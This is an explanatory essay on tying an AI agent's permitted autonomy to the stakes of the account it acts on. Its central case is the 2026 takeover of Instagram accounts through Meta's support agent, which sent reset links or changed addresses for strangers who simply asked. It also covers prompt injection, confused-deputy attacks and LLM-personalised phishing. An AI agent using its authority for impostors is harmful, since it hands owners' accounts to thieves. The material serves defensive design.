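# Scaling an AI agent's permitted autonomy to the stakes of the account or asset it acts upon

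## What it means to tie an agent's autonomy to the stakes

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. For example, it can reset a user's password instead of only explaining how to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes such a system as a language model joined to tools, outside data, memory and planning steps. The model interprets the situation and picks an action, and the tools carry it out. The harm an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the privileges its operator has given it.

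Those privileges often cover a whole class of things, such as every customer account or every server a company owns, but these are seldom equally valuable. The object of an action is the particular account, asset, record or system it changes. The stakes are the harm that follows if the action is wrong or unauthorised, including how hard it is to undo. Permitted autonomy is what the agent may do without further proof or anyone's approval. Scaling permitted autonomy to the stakes means letting the agent do less on its own as the object becomes more valuable or harder to repair.

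People ask support chats every day to change the email address on their account because they have changed jobs or lost an old mailbox. The same request can give someone else control of the account. Many services send password-reset links to the address on file, so whoever controls the new address can reset the password and lock the owner out. This is called an account takeover.

Suppose the request arrives for three different accounts. The first is a private account that holds old photographs and a list of contacts, and its owner has not logged in for years. The second belongs to a head of state and reaches millions of people. A false announcement from it can alarm markets and other governments before anyone takes it down, and recovering the account an hour later does not undo the effects. The third is a company's administrator account. It may have no followers, but its holder can create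 users, reset colleagues' passwords and switch off security settings, so the harm spreads to everything the account controls.

Risk depends on both the stakes and the likelihood of harm. A request about the dormant account might be more suspicious than one about the head of state's and still have lower stakes. The Australian-led guidance tells organisations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility; impact and reversibility make up the stakes. The harm can also fall on someone who made no request of the agent. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

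### Action, requester and object

A rule about what an agent may do can depend on the kind of action, who is requesting it, and the object acted on. Computer security has long treated these as separate factors. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined attribute-based access control. Under this method, a system checks the attributes of the requester, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a written policy to decide whether to allow the operation.

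*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard published by the OpenID Foundation, defines how one program can send such a question to another. An enforcement point sends a request to check whether the action may go ahead, and a decision point returns a decision. The messages are built from a subject, an action, a resource (the object), a context and a decision. For the support request, the question would be whether this person, in this chat, may change the email address of account 123.

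A check of this kind becomes a gate when it sits outside the model and blocks the action until stated conditions hold. Its position matters because an attacker who manipulates the model does not change the policy by doing so. For the same reason, the Australian-led guidance recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval.

Much current advice bases an agent's autonomy on the action it is taking. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval.

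If an operator classifies by action alone, every email address change falls into the same tier. In the lowest tier, the agent could change the address on the head of state's account as readily as on the dormant one, while in the highest, a reviewer would have to approve the change for every user who lost a mailbox. AWS argues against uniform oversight because it either slows routine work severely or lets a high-consequence decision slip through. The same argument applies within a single kind of action when its objects differ this much. AWS's wording leaves room for an operator to count the object as part of an action's "impact", but the operator cannot determine that impact from the action's name alone.

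The Australian-led guidance gives an example of what goes wrong. An organisation gives an update agent write access across the file system so that it can install patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permission to write to files does not depend on which files they are or who is asking.

For some actions, it hardly matters which account or asset the agent acts on. Under the same guidance, every request to delete audit records would wait until a person had reviewed it, whichever record it concerned. Email changes are different because the harm varies widely from account to account.

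An agent's autonomy should depend on the account or asset it acts on, even when the system checks the requester's identity, because no identity check is certain. If the system knew for certain that the owner was asking, most of the danger would disappear, though a mistyped address could still lock the owner out. But suppose a check lets through one impostor in a thousand. An operator might accept that error rate on dormant accounts, but not on an account where a single impostor can cause an international incident.

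### From proceeding to refusing

A gate can do more than allow or block. The Dutch government's profile of the authorisation standard, which Logius publishes, includes an example of a decision that requests step-up authentication, meaning stronger proof of identity. In rough order of strictness, these are the responses open to a system that receives the email request:

| Response | What happens to the email change |
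| --- | --- |
| Proceed | The agent changes the address at once. |
| Proceed and notify | The agent changes the address and alerts the owner or the operator. |
| Step-up check | The agent demands an extra proof of identity or intent, such as a code from a registered phone, before going ahead. |
| Delay | The system waits for a set period, during which the owner can cancel. |
| Human handoff | The agent passes the decision, or the whole case, to a person. |
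| Refusal | The agent does not make the change. |

The order is only rough, since the strength of each response depends on the circumstances. A notice protects an owner who reads it in time to reverse the change. It does little for the dormant account if the owner has abandoned the old mailbox, or for the head of state if the false announcement goes out within minutes. A delay gives the owner more time to read the notice and act, but it also makes a genuine owner who cannot log in wait. A system might also combine responses, for example by requiring a code, then waiting a day, then handing the case to a member of staff.

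Requiring human approval is only as strict as the person reviewing the request. AWS recommends that each approval request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the task history. If nobody answers, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default so that the agent doesn't stall. For an email change, the safe default is presumably to keep the old address.

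### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

Authentication confirms who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that person may do. An employee who logs in with a password and a security key has authenticated, but may still not be authorised to change the administrator's email address. A step-up check strengthens authentication, whereas requiring a second administrator to agree to the change is an authorisation rule.

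A person who asks support to change the address on an account has often lost access to both the old address and the password, and so cannot authenticate in the usual way. The agent has to act for someone it cannot easily identify, using powers that this person does not have.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad powers that someone who lacks those powers induces to use them. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had the right to write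 there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart. He rejects the obvious fix of making the compiler check for the billing file's name, because other files in the directory were also sensitive and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Anyone who keeps a list of high-stakes accounts has the same problem.

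Hardy prefers to solve this with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. A support agent could work the same way for an owner who is logged in, using only the authority that comes with that login. This helps much less when the owner is locked out and has no such authority to pass on. The agent must then use the company's power over all accounts, so it matters again which account it is acting on.

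David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". The model processes instructions and data as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in what an agent reads to make it act against its user or operator.

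David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a tool can change the email address on any account, the worst case is an attacker using it on the account where that would do the most damage, even if people rarely ask about that account. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers say they took over high-profile Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses.

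### Autonomy as a design choice

It might seem that an agent good enough to handle support requests should handle them alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separate the two matters. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user:

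- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent to a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

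To show that these levels are a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. If the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan for the user to edit, and the two divide the work. An approver is shown the plan for information only, and the agent stops for things such as a missing password.

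Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that in a more recent scale, by Morris and colleagues (2023), autonomy rises with the generality of the AI system. If Feng and colleagues are right, greater generality or capability alone does not justify permitting a model more autonomy.

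*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* considers the operator level suitable for high-stakes work and the approver level suitable for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. But it assigns levels to agents, and an agent that changes email addresses may need a different level for each account. It also treats whoever issues the request as the user. In an attempted account takeover, that is the attacker, so consent has to come from the real owner or from staff. The paper leaves open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

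### The main answers

Those who favour tiers by stakes think an agent's permitted autonomy should depend on the stakes of the object it acts on. The agent might change the dormant account's address after an ordinary check, while the same change to the other two accounts would require a delay or a human decision. The Australian-led guidance recommends similar tiers for actions, with approval by several agents at moderate stakes and by a person as well at high stakes. Tiers keep routine requests quick and save reviewers' time for the cases where an error would do the most harm. However, they depend on the system recognising a valuable account before it acts, and they leave the owners of other accounts with weaker protection.

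With a single strict rule for all accounts, nobody has to maintain a list of valuable ones, and attackers gain nothing by finding one that was left off. But the owner of a dormant account must then pass the same checks as a head of state. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the total burden the checks place on users.

The remaining option is not to let the agent change the email address at all. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and depends partly on the agent's tools, so removing the email-change tool reduces its agency. The Australian-led guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which favours this option, and David C suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The agent could still explain the procedure and collect the details. Someone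 or something else, such as a clerk or a web form, would then make the change and would need a rule for how much proof to demand on each of the three accounts.

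## The 2026 takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support agent

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave an AI agent a role in account recovery, the procedure that restores access to an owner who can no longer log in. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, quoted a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account through the existing procedure could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta previewed a new support assistant in December 2025 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The company credited AI with making recovery faster and simpler, and reported a relative increase of more than 30% in successful recoveries of hacked accounts in the United States and Canada that year.

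Meta (2026) launched the assistant widely in March, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings, and Meta planned to extend these powers to Instagram later. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada. Techlicious pointed out that nobody could opt out of it.

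Meta wrote that staff would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. These examples are classified by type of action, like the tiers that AWS recommends. They did not include account recovery, and the launch post mentioned no limit based on whose account it was.

### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the takeovers to a bug in an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support, which press reports treat as part of the support assistant. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password-reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user supplied differed from the one on file, but it did not check this properly and sent links to addresses that had no connection with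 the account. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires another proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone.

404 Media reported that hackers asked the agent to link a new email address to the account, while Meta wrote in its letter only that a reset link went to an address not associated with the account. In both versions, a stranger received an email that let them reset the password.

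Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach began on 17 April and that the company discovered it about six weeks later, on 31 May, Gizmodo reported. Attackers may have known of the flaw before the breach began, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that people on Telegram had been discussing it since March.

The abuse was discovered on the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels, so publicity may have exposed it before Meta's own monitoring did. Meta's March launch post described early tests in which AI prevented an account takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. If that system was running on Instagram in April and May, it failed to stop a large number of takeovers.

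### Who lost their accounts

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta counted 37 in Nebraska and called this an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from genuine owners. The overall total probably includes some genuine owners too, if Meta counted the same way elsewhere. Intruders could have read direct messages, dates of birth and contact details, but Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had accessed.

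Most of the press coverage concerned a few prominent accounts. Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, with pro-Iranian images and messages. The beauty retailer Sephora also lost its account. The Obama account had been dormant since January 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*. Meta confirmed that it was hacked but disputed that this happened through the support agent, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, so the best-known case may not be part of this incident.

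Other attackers wanted the username itself. Instagram's earliest users claimed short or common words as names, which traders call "OG" handles and have sold on a grey market for years. Thieves used to need phishing, access to the owner's email or a SIM swap, in which a bribed phone-company insider moves the victim's number to the thief's SIM card, but with the support agent they needed none of these. The Next Web found apparently stolen handles for sale in Telegram channels, including common first names and the names of countries.

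A handle can be worth a lot even if few people follow the account. The Decoder reported that such handles can sell for six-figure sums. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* put the combined value of two reportedly stolen handles, @hey and @jowo, at over $1 million. These are estimates of resale value, and some of the figures in circulation come from the hackers, so they are weak evidence of what buyers paid, though better evidence of what the thieves were looking for.

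Some owners could undo the harm more easily than others. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, got an account back in about five to ten minutes, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Other victims told 404 Media that they could not take their problem to a human.

### Whether MFA protected accounts

News outlets disagreed on whether multi-factor authentication (MFA) stopped the attack. The Decoder and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* both reported that attackers bypassed it entirely. The latter cited Wong's claim that someone had taken over a secondary account with a four-letter name even though MFA was on.

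However, Meta wrote in its letter that the attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled MFA. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released a video of the method said the same. Their account is somewhat credible because people showing off an attack have more reason to exaggerate its reach than to admit a limit. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to clarify that attackers had targeted MFA accounts with password resets but had not compromised them.

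Much of the conflict may be over the meaning of "bypass". The system issued reset links without asking for a second proof of identity, so attackers did get past MFA at that step, but they still faced it at the login page. The agent had acted wrongly on these accounts, and this separate control limited the damage.

Wong's claim does not fit this explanation. Meta's count of potentially affected accounts cannot be used to check it, because the count included only accounts without MFA. But Wong reported the loss after Meta had announced its fix, so the thief may have used another route. In the headline of its report on @hey and @jowo, IBTimes UK attributed the defeat of MFA to AI video generators, which were not involved in the failure Meta described. MFA probably protected accounts from the flaw in the recovery tool, with at least one contested exception.

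### A faulty check or a persuaded agent

Meta and its critics disagree about what kind of failure this was. Meta wrote that the recovery tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. By this account, the AI had little to do with the failure, because an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would also have sent the links to strangers.

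Several security experts thought attackers had talked the agent into misusing its powers. Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection, and Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who once targeted people were now targeting agents. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

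There is little public evidence that the attackers persuaded the model to break a rule. The message that 404 Media published is a short, polite request to link a new address. It contains no hidden instruction or elaborate story, and an honest customer might have typed much the same thing. Nothing made public shows that Meta had instructed the model to refuse such requests, so it is unclear whether the attackers had any such instruction to overcome. The case looks closer to Hardy's confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

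Knowing whether the agent ever refused attackers' requests, and whether rewording those requests then changed the result, would help. Meta has the logs that could show this. It also has an interest in the answer, since a company spending heavily on AI would rather report a routine bug than an agent that attackers could fool. On the other hand, misdescribing a breach in a formal notice to a state's attorney general would be risky.

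If Meta is right, it needs to repair the comparison, test it, and look for the same fault everywhere else its software resets passwords. The agent could then return to service with the same powers. If the critics are right, repairing one comparison is not enough. The operator must also take the decision away from the model, because the next attacker will tell it a more convincing story.

These remedies overlap in practice, because a comparison that works as a gate stops a persuasive attacker as well as a blunt one. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", a fair description under either theory.

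A strict match to the email address on file shuts out owners who have lost access to that mailbox, along with impostors, so the company needs another way to decide whom to believe. If the agent decides by weighing what people tell it, how easily it can be persuaded matters again, however well the original check works.

### What Meta switched off

Meta disabled the recovery tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled the outstanding reset links, according to its letter. It put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told the owners to reset their passwords. Meta promised not to relaunch the tool until the system verified email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset. It was also reviewing similar recovery procedures across its platforms. These measures apply to accounts in general, and Meta proposed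 no separate treatment in the letter for prominent or valuable ones.

On 2 June, a day after Meta's spokesman said the problem was solved, more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority relayed a claim that Meta had removed only the button for the tool and left the underlying connection open. That claim contradicts the letter and came from members of a channel that traded in such methods. Meta was also sending out password-reset notices that week, which worried owners could easily have mistaken for new attacks. Doubts about the claim and confusion over the notices do not explain every reported loss.

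It is unclear whether the tool has returned to Instagram. In September 2026, Meta's product page, *Customer support*, still advertised password resets and help with regaining access as "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram". It also still described a limited rollout to logged-out users in the United States and Canada.

No lawsuit or regulator's ruling over the incident appears to have become public by early December 2026. Victims who sue may struggle to show that Meta broke a promise in its terms of service. In January a federal judge dismissed, for now, a proposed class action by Facebook users who had lost their accounts to hackers. The users had not identified any such broken promise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026).

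### What a stricter tier would have changed

Even if Meta had barred the agent in March from recovering prominent or valuable accounts and had sent those requests to trained staff, the rule would not have helped unless it ran separately from the faulty code. If the stricter process for those accounts had only added a more careful comparison of email addresses in the same part of the software, the bug could have defeated the checks for both those accounts and ordinary ones.

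A separate rule would probably have protected Bentivegna and Sephora. Their importance is easy to recognise, and Meta already had some means of telling who is prominent, since it reported in March that it was using AI to catch accounts impersonating celebrities and other high-profile people. Staff would still have had to spot the impostor, and attackers deceive human help desks too. But each attempt would have required a conversation with a person, and a run of odd requests about famous accounts might have alerted someone before the end of May.

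If Meta is right that the attackers took over the Obama White House account by another method, a limit on the agent would have made no difference. If Meta is wrong, the agent would have had to refuse the request to protect the account, or pass it to staff who could contact the former president's office. A warning to the owner would have done little because nobody had posted for nine years, and a rule requiring prominent users to switch on MFA would not have protected an account that nobody logged into.

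A tier based on fame or follower numbers would have missed short usernames. Meta could have added a rule for names of up to four letters, which would have covered @hey, @jowo and Wong's secondary account. But that rule would have missed the five-letter handle that Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, reported losing, according to Android Authority. It would also have missed most country names and many first names. To protect those, Meta would have had to track grey-market prices and keep its list of protected names up to date.

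Even a perfect list of important accounts would have left most of the victims exposed. Meta has published no breakdown of the 20,225, but if one in ten had qualified for the stricter tier, about 18,200 would still have depended on the broken check. The comparison that Meta had meant to make would have protected them. It adds no work for an owner who still has the mailbox on file, so there was no reason to reserve it for important accounts.

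A stricter tier is more useful as a second barrier for when the one shared by all accounts fails, as it did here for six weeks. MFA was that second barrier for owners who had switched it on, famous or not. Notices to the contact on file could have given other owners a chance to object, but IBTimes UK reported that the system sent no such confirmation before making changes. Notices alone would have been a weak barrier, since Wong received several messages about attempted resets and still lost the account. Owners would also have needed time to cancel the change.

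A tier protecting valuable usernames such as @hey might have indirectly protected some ordinary accounts too, because thieves who could no longer steal those names might have lost interest in the flaw. They might equally have moved on to less valuable names, since each further request to the agent took almost no effort.

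## How attackers choose their targets

An attacker who knows how to make a support agent change email addresses still has to decide whose address to change. An operator has good reason to put its strictest checks on valuable accounts if attackers concentrate on them, but those checks will spare only a few victims if attackers take whichever accounts are easiest to reach.

### Attacking one person or a million

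In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that security engineers' traditional model, in which one defender faces one attacker who tries every method until something works, cannot describe everyone's situation. The Internet had about two billion users when he wrote, so even two million full-time attackers would have had a thousand users each. Most people also ignore most security advice without coming to regular harm, which would be hard to explain if each of them faced a determined attacker.

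For attackers who want money, Herley starts from a profit condition:

E{G} − C > 0

Here G is the gain from an attack, E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failed ones, and C is the cost of an attack. A thief who makes $1,000 from one target in a hundred and nothing from the rest has an average gain of $10, and loses money if each attempt costs $11. C must include the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash.

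Attacks differ in how their total cost grows with N, the number of people the attacker goes after. In a scalable attack, doubling that number adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

The symbol ≪ means "much less than". Bulk phishing works this way, because a criminal who has written the email and built the fake login page pays almost nothing to reach another million addresses. In a targeted attack, which Herley calls non-scalable, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims:

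C(N) ∝ N

An attacker who looks up where people went to school to answer their security questions spends as long on the thousandth victim as on the first. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly argues that knowing a dog's name may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would take far more effort than the information is worth.

Scalable attacks reach many more people, so targeted attackers can compete only by earning more from each victim. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, they need value that is both visible and very concentrated. If they can't see the value beforehand, they waste effort on people who own nothing worth taking. Choosing victims carefully also gains them little unless a few people own far more than the rest. Wealth and fame are concentrated in this way. The paper puts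 the share of people in the United States with above-average wealth at under 2%, since a few huge fortunes pull up the average, so an attacker who needs an above-average victim can ignore almost everyone.

The usernames that thieves took through Meta's agent fit this description closely. Anyone can see that @hey is short, and very few names are like it.

### Finding the people worth attacking

Even if some people are worth the effort, the attacker has to work out which ones. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and the attacker could make money from it. Suppose that a fraction d of a population of N people is viable. The attacker looks for telltale signs, such as an address or an occupation, and attacks everyone who shows them. Those signs pick out a share tp of the viable people (the true-positive rate) and, by mistake, a share fp of everyone else (the false-positive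 rate). The results are:

- successful attacks: d × tp × N
- wasted attacks: (1 − d) × fp × N

Now suppose that at least a fraction T of all attacks must succeed for the attacker to stay in business. When d and T are both small, nearly all the attacks are wasted ones, and their number is close to fp × N. The successes must then come to at least T × fp × N. Cancelling N and rearranging gives Herley's condition:

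tp / fp ≥ T / d

In his example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed. T/d is then 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500, so the telltale signs must be 500 times commoner among viable targets than among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. An attacker whose signs pick out half of them gets 50 successes and can afford 1,000 attacks in all. The same signs may therefore mislead the attacker about no more than 950 of the other 999,900 residents, which is fewer than one in a thousand. (The exact ratio is 526; the simplification accounts for the difference.)

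Few tests are that good. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. An equally accurate test for viable victims would give the attacker in this example one success in about 690 attempts. Attackers can raise the ratio by targeting only the most likely victims, but then they miss most of the people they could have robbed. They also struggle to improve their test, since they need many past victims to learn what victims have in common.

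Some attackers use a pitch that makes unpromising victims rule themselves out. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley argues that the absurdity of the classic email about an African fortune helps the sender. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but following up on each reply takes a lot of work. Because only the most gullible will answer such a story, the scammer avoids spending weeks on people who would never pay.

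Herley also warns that "rich does not mean viable". Everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, yet few thieves could get at their money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers they discover, so a thief with a stolen password still needs a "money mule" to accept the transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can recall. Each mule can be used only once or twice. An account with high stakes for its owner is therefore not always valuable to a thief. An attacker could do enormous damage with a company's administrator account, but an outsider may not know which employee holds it or how to profit from it.

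The model rests on few measurements of what attackers spend, and it covers only attackers who want money. But researchers can check its prediction that attackers rarely spend effort on individual victims and that most people face only attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat.

### What bulk email shows

*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) studied about 1.2 billion emails to Gmail users that Google's systems had flagged as phishing or malware between April and August 2020. On average, 17.0 million users a week received at least one. For each week, the researchers compared these users with a sample of those who had received none, using logistic regression to estimate how much each trait raised the odds of receiving such an email when the other traits were held constant.

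Users whose email address had leaked in another company's data breach had 5.2 times the odds of receiving an attack, although the estimate varied widely from week to week. The most active Gmail users' odds were higher than inactive users' by about the same factor. People over 65 had 1.5 times the odds of those aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 to 64 had slightly higher odds than those over 65.

Attackers seem to target mostly people whose addresses are easy to find. A breach puts an address on lists that criminals trade, and active users give theirs to more websites. The researchers suggest that attackers may prefer older people because they consider them easier to deceive, but also note that older users may simply have left more traces online. The study had no direct measure of how much an account was worth.

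The study measures bulk mail, so it provides little evidence about hand-picked victims. To protect users' anonymity, the researchers analyzed only combinations of traits that covered at least 50 people, which rules out anything as specific as holding high office. They also tracked only campaigns that reached 50 or more users in a week. The 1.2 billion emails could have included one written for a single government minister without affecting any of the results. Gmail had caught these emails, so the results show who was sent phishing emails rather than who lost an account.

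### Hackers for hire

In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues studied attackers who work on one victim at a time. Posing as customers, they asked 27 online services to break into the Gmail accounts of invented people, complete with websites, colleagues or spouses, and mailboxes full of old messages. Ten services never replied, nine declined, three appeared to be scams, and only five made a real attempt.

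Those five put in effort that does not scale. Four relied on phishing, and victims received about ten emails on average over up to 25 days. Some messages impersonated an associate of the victim. The hackers adapted when they met resistance and charged more, roughly doubling the price when they found that an account had MFA. Most advertised prices in the study ran from $100 to $500. One service raised its price for a Gmail account from about $125 in 2017 to about $400 by late 2018, which suggests that Google's defences were making the work harder.

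Google then recognised the software that three of the services used to log in, and searched its records for other victims. It found 372 real targets in seven months of 2018. That is a minimum, because people who received a phishing email but never entered their password left no trace. Mirian and colleagues cite an estimate that ready-made phishing kits affected 12 million users a year, so the number of targets is still tiny by comparison, which fits Herley's prediction.

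The prices also show why attackers may target accounts that aren't obviously valuable. The customer chooses the target, and the service earns its fee whatever the mailbox contains. A few hundred dollars is not much to someone who badly wants to read the email of a former partner or a business rival. Google's records showed how many accounts were targeted, but not why. Many of those accounts may have looked ordinary to everyone except the customer.

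### What intruders do with an account

The hired hackers wanted the contents of the mailbox. After logging in, they deleted Google's alerts about the new login and left the password unchanged. All but one of the hacking services that got in used Google's export feature to download the victim's email all at once.

Intruders in company accounts often take longer. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined the Microsoft Office 365 logs of 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organisations, using unfamiliar places and devices to tell the intruder's logins from the owner's. In 51% of the accounts, the intruder was active on more than one day. In about a third, the timing suggested that one person had broken in and then sold the access to someone else.

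If that reading is right, thieves need not know what an account is worth before stealing it. They can break into the easiest accounts and leave buyers to pick out the valuable ones. But buyers do not seem to have searched most accounts thoroughly. In 78% of the accounts, intruders opened only email applications, not the company's shared files or other services. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the accounts gave access to little else of interest or attackers had not yet learned to exploit what else was there. The sample contains only break-ins that a security company had detected, and more careful intruders may behave differently.

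Reading through a stranger's files to find what is valuable is slow work for a person. A language model can do it quickly.

### When studying each victim becomes cheap

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) argues that attackers have always had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and an elaborate attack on a few. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, is a crude attack. Every victim gets the same threat, although many would pay more to keep a particular secret than to get their files back. A language model can search every machine for that secret, so attackers can tailor the threat to each victim and still attack millions.

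To test this, the researchers used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched the emails for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The researchers then gave a model all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. Without further help, it worked out from many small clues that one married employee was having an affair with a colleague, without needing a single message that stated it.

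This was not yet a good way to make money. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Only one model could reliably find the affair, and running it on everyone's emails would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model searched a million random images from the web at about one cent each and found 12 with real financial information, at a cost of over $800 apiece. The Enron emails are also an easy test in one respect, because they have been public for so long that the model may have been trained on them.

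Carlini and colleagues tried the same approach on neglected software. They gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and it reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The run cost $270, too much for programs with so few users. But they expected prices to keep falling, and noted that a small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of the price.

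Herley's condition implies that the cheaper an attempt is, the less it matters whether the target looks valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful attack brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $50. One attempt in 20 must then succeed for the attacker to break even. If 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target, the attacker needs signs that are 500 times more common among viable targets than in the whole population. If an attempt costs three cents, one success in about 33,000 is enough, so the attacker can make money by attacking everyone.

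*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment covering more than 7,700 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. For people with information about them online, a chain of language models searched the web for the person's email address, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. Each tailored email cost about three cents. Ten percent of the people who received one clicked the link, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each victim got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or about 24%.

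Tailoring probably explains only part of the difference between 4% and 10%, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing. Among people with public profiles who received generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. All the emails also bypassed the spam filter, and a click alone does not give an attacker control of an account. On the other hand, the university had warned its staff to expect phishing, and the models were small and ran on a single processor.

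People with the most information online clicked on tailored emails at about half the rate of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles and kept to the few known facts when given short ones. A more capable model might not have this weakness. In this experiment, though, automated tailoring worked best on people with modest public profiles, whom a human attacker would have had less reason to research.

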